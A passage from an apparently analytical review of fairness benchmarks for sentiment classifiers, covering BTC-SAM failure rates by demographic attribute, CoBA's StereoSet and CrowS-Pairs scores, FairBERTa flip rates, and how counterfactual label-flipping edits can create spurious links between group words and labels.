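A filter removes cases whose versions are identical, and people check the rest. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,898 test cases this way, with about four versions each. Kardkovács and colleagues ran them on 14 publicly available models, including some that classify emotions or the tone of financial news. A model fails a case if any two versions get different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart.

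The failure rates range from 6% for gender to 21% for disability, but they aren't directly comparable because a case with five groups has more chances to fail than a case with two. The last column shows the expected failure rate if each group after the first independently had a 5.8% chance of causing a failure, the same chance as the second gender.

| Attribute | Groups compared | Average failure rate | Expected from the gender rate |
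| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Age | 3 | 11.0% | 11% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% | 16% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% | 16% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% | 16% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% | 21% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% | 21% |

By this rough calculation, the models are about as sensitive to age, religion and sexual orientation as to gender, more sensitive to disability, and less sensitive to race and nationality. Reporting the failure rate per pair of groups would make the comparison much easier.

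Failure rates varied more between models than between attributes. On religion, they ranged from 4.3% to 47.7%. A version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2 had the lowest rate, and it also had the lowest rates on nationality (3.0%) and disability (6.6%). An ordinary classifier trained on film reviews may therefore fail less often on group words than many other models that people download.

Kardkovács and colleagues argue that varied wording exposes biases that simpler sentences miss. In one example, a sentence about someone "immersed" in coding originally passed but failed when the language model moved the "immersed" phrase to the beginning. For the average model, only about 51 of the 3,575 reworded cases and 8 of the 873 restructured ones revealed a bias that the basic sentences hadn't, or roughly 1% of each. By comparison, about 13% of the basic cases failed.

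Some failures may also reflect differences between the paired sentences other than the group. In one published pair, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is a compliment and "tactile" isn't, so a sentiment classifier should arguably score the sentence with "vibrant" higher. Anyone who uses generated pairs should discard those in which an opinion word changes along with the group.

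BTC-SAM tests existing models but doesn't examine whether training on swapped copies improves them. A simple way to find out would be to run its test cases on a classifier before and after that training. These cases would also be a harder test than templates like "Monica feels angry".

### CoBA's gender scores come from a model that doesn't predict sentiment

Jin and colleagues report that their program, CoBA, greatly reduces gender bias as measured by StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. These datasets contain pairs of sentences, such as a stereotype and a version that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

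| Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| BERT with further pretraining on IMDb | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Best score from the three rival methods | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| BERT with further pretraining on IMDb and CoBA's copies | 51.4 | 52.0 |

The models in the second and last rows both trained on IMDb reviews, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The copies must therefore have moved the scores toward 50.

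But these models were trained further on BERT's pretraining task, predicting hidden words, and not on labeling reviews. The scores measure which words BERT expects in a sentence about a man or a woman. Even if those expectations are neutral, a sentiment classifier can have a gender gap because it can learn one from the labels used for fine-tuning, for example if 30% of the "actress" reviews and 60% of the "actor" reviews are positive.

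A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and its opposite in the other half would also score 50 and look neutral.

### Whether such scores carry over to a classifier

Qian and colleagues measured the same pretrained models before and after fine-tuning, so their results offer some evidence on this. The table compares RoBERTa with FairBERTa, both fine-tuned on the original texts, so any difference must come from pretraining. HolisticBias, another test of pretrained models, gives the share of comparisons between groups in which the model's predictions differ significantly. CrowS-Pairs here covers age and race as well as gender.

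| Model | CrowS-Pairs | HolisticBias | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | 56.1 | 0.32 | 2.55% | 5.0% |
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | 56.0 | 0.27 | 2.55% | 3.9% |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 54.3 | 0.27 | 4.08% | 5.7% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 56.2 | 0.24 | 2.55% | 4.7% |

Pretraining on rewritten text lowered the average flip rate by about one point for both the 3 GB and 16 GB models, so some of its effect remained after fine-tuning. The last column again uses simple averages. The paper's own averages show the opposite result for the 16 GB models, although its text describes FairBERTa as better at both sizes. On SST-2 alone, the flip rates were the same at 3 GB and differed by perhaps three sentences at 16 GB.

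The average flip rate improved at both 3 GB and 16 GB, but the CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed at 3 GB and got worse at 16 GB. The HolisticBias score improved in both cases. Two comparisons are too few to establish that HolisticBias is the better predictor, but they do show that a good CrowS-Pairs score can't replace testing the finished classifier.

Other researchers have had mixed results too. Qian and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2021), who found that bias in a pretrained model often affects the tasks it is later used for. They also cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) and Cao and colleagues (2022), who found that bias scores for pretrained models don't always correlate with those for finished models.

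CoBA's copies may well make a sentiment classifier less sensitive to gender. Jin and colleagues could test this with little extra work, since they already fine-tuned BERT on IMDb with and without the copies for their accuracy tests. They would need to swap the gendered words in the test reviews and compare how often each classifier's prediction flips.

### When flipping the label makes errors on group words worse

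Edits that reverse the label can increase a classifier's reliance on group words. Qian and colleagues describe a hate speech classifier that Sen and colleagues (2022) built by training BERT on edited texts. It did better on texts from other sources, but it more often mislabeled harmless mentions of a group as hateful.

One possible explanation is that editors change the group words themselves. Suppose 50 hateful and 50 harmless posts mention a certain group, so the word predicts nothing. To make the hateful posts harmless, editors delete the group's name from 30 of them and keep it in 20. To make the harmless posts hateful, they add an insult and keep the name in all 50. The word now occurs in 100 hateful and 70 harmless posts, so 59% of the posts that contain it are hateful. The edits have created a link that wasn't in the original data. (The numbers are invented, and Sen and colleagues'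 result may have other causes.)

This should be less of a problem for sentiment. Some definitions of hate speech require an attack on a particular group, so removing the mention of the group can be enough to change the label. A review's sentiment rarely depends on whom it mentions. An editor who changes "The actress is terrible" to "The actress is wonderful" has no reason to remove "actress", so the copy still helps to balance how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews.

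The risk is higher when the rewriting is freer, because a language model may drop or replace a group word while changing the opinion. It is also higher if the program treats group words as carrying sentiment, as when Yang and colleagues' program changed "her" to "their" to flip a prediction. If group words disappear more often from copies with one label than from copies with the other, the copies can create a link between those words and a label, as in the hate speech example.

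Counting group words in the copies, separately for each label, would catch this before training. After training, the closest equivalent of Sen and colleagues' test is to compare how often the classifier labels positive reviews negative when they mention women and when they mention men. Swapping the group words in those reviews then shows whether the words cause the difference or whether the reviews that mention women are harder to classify for other reasons.
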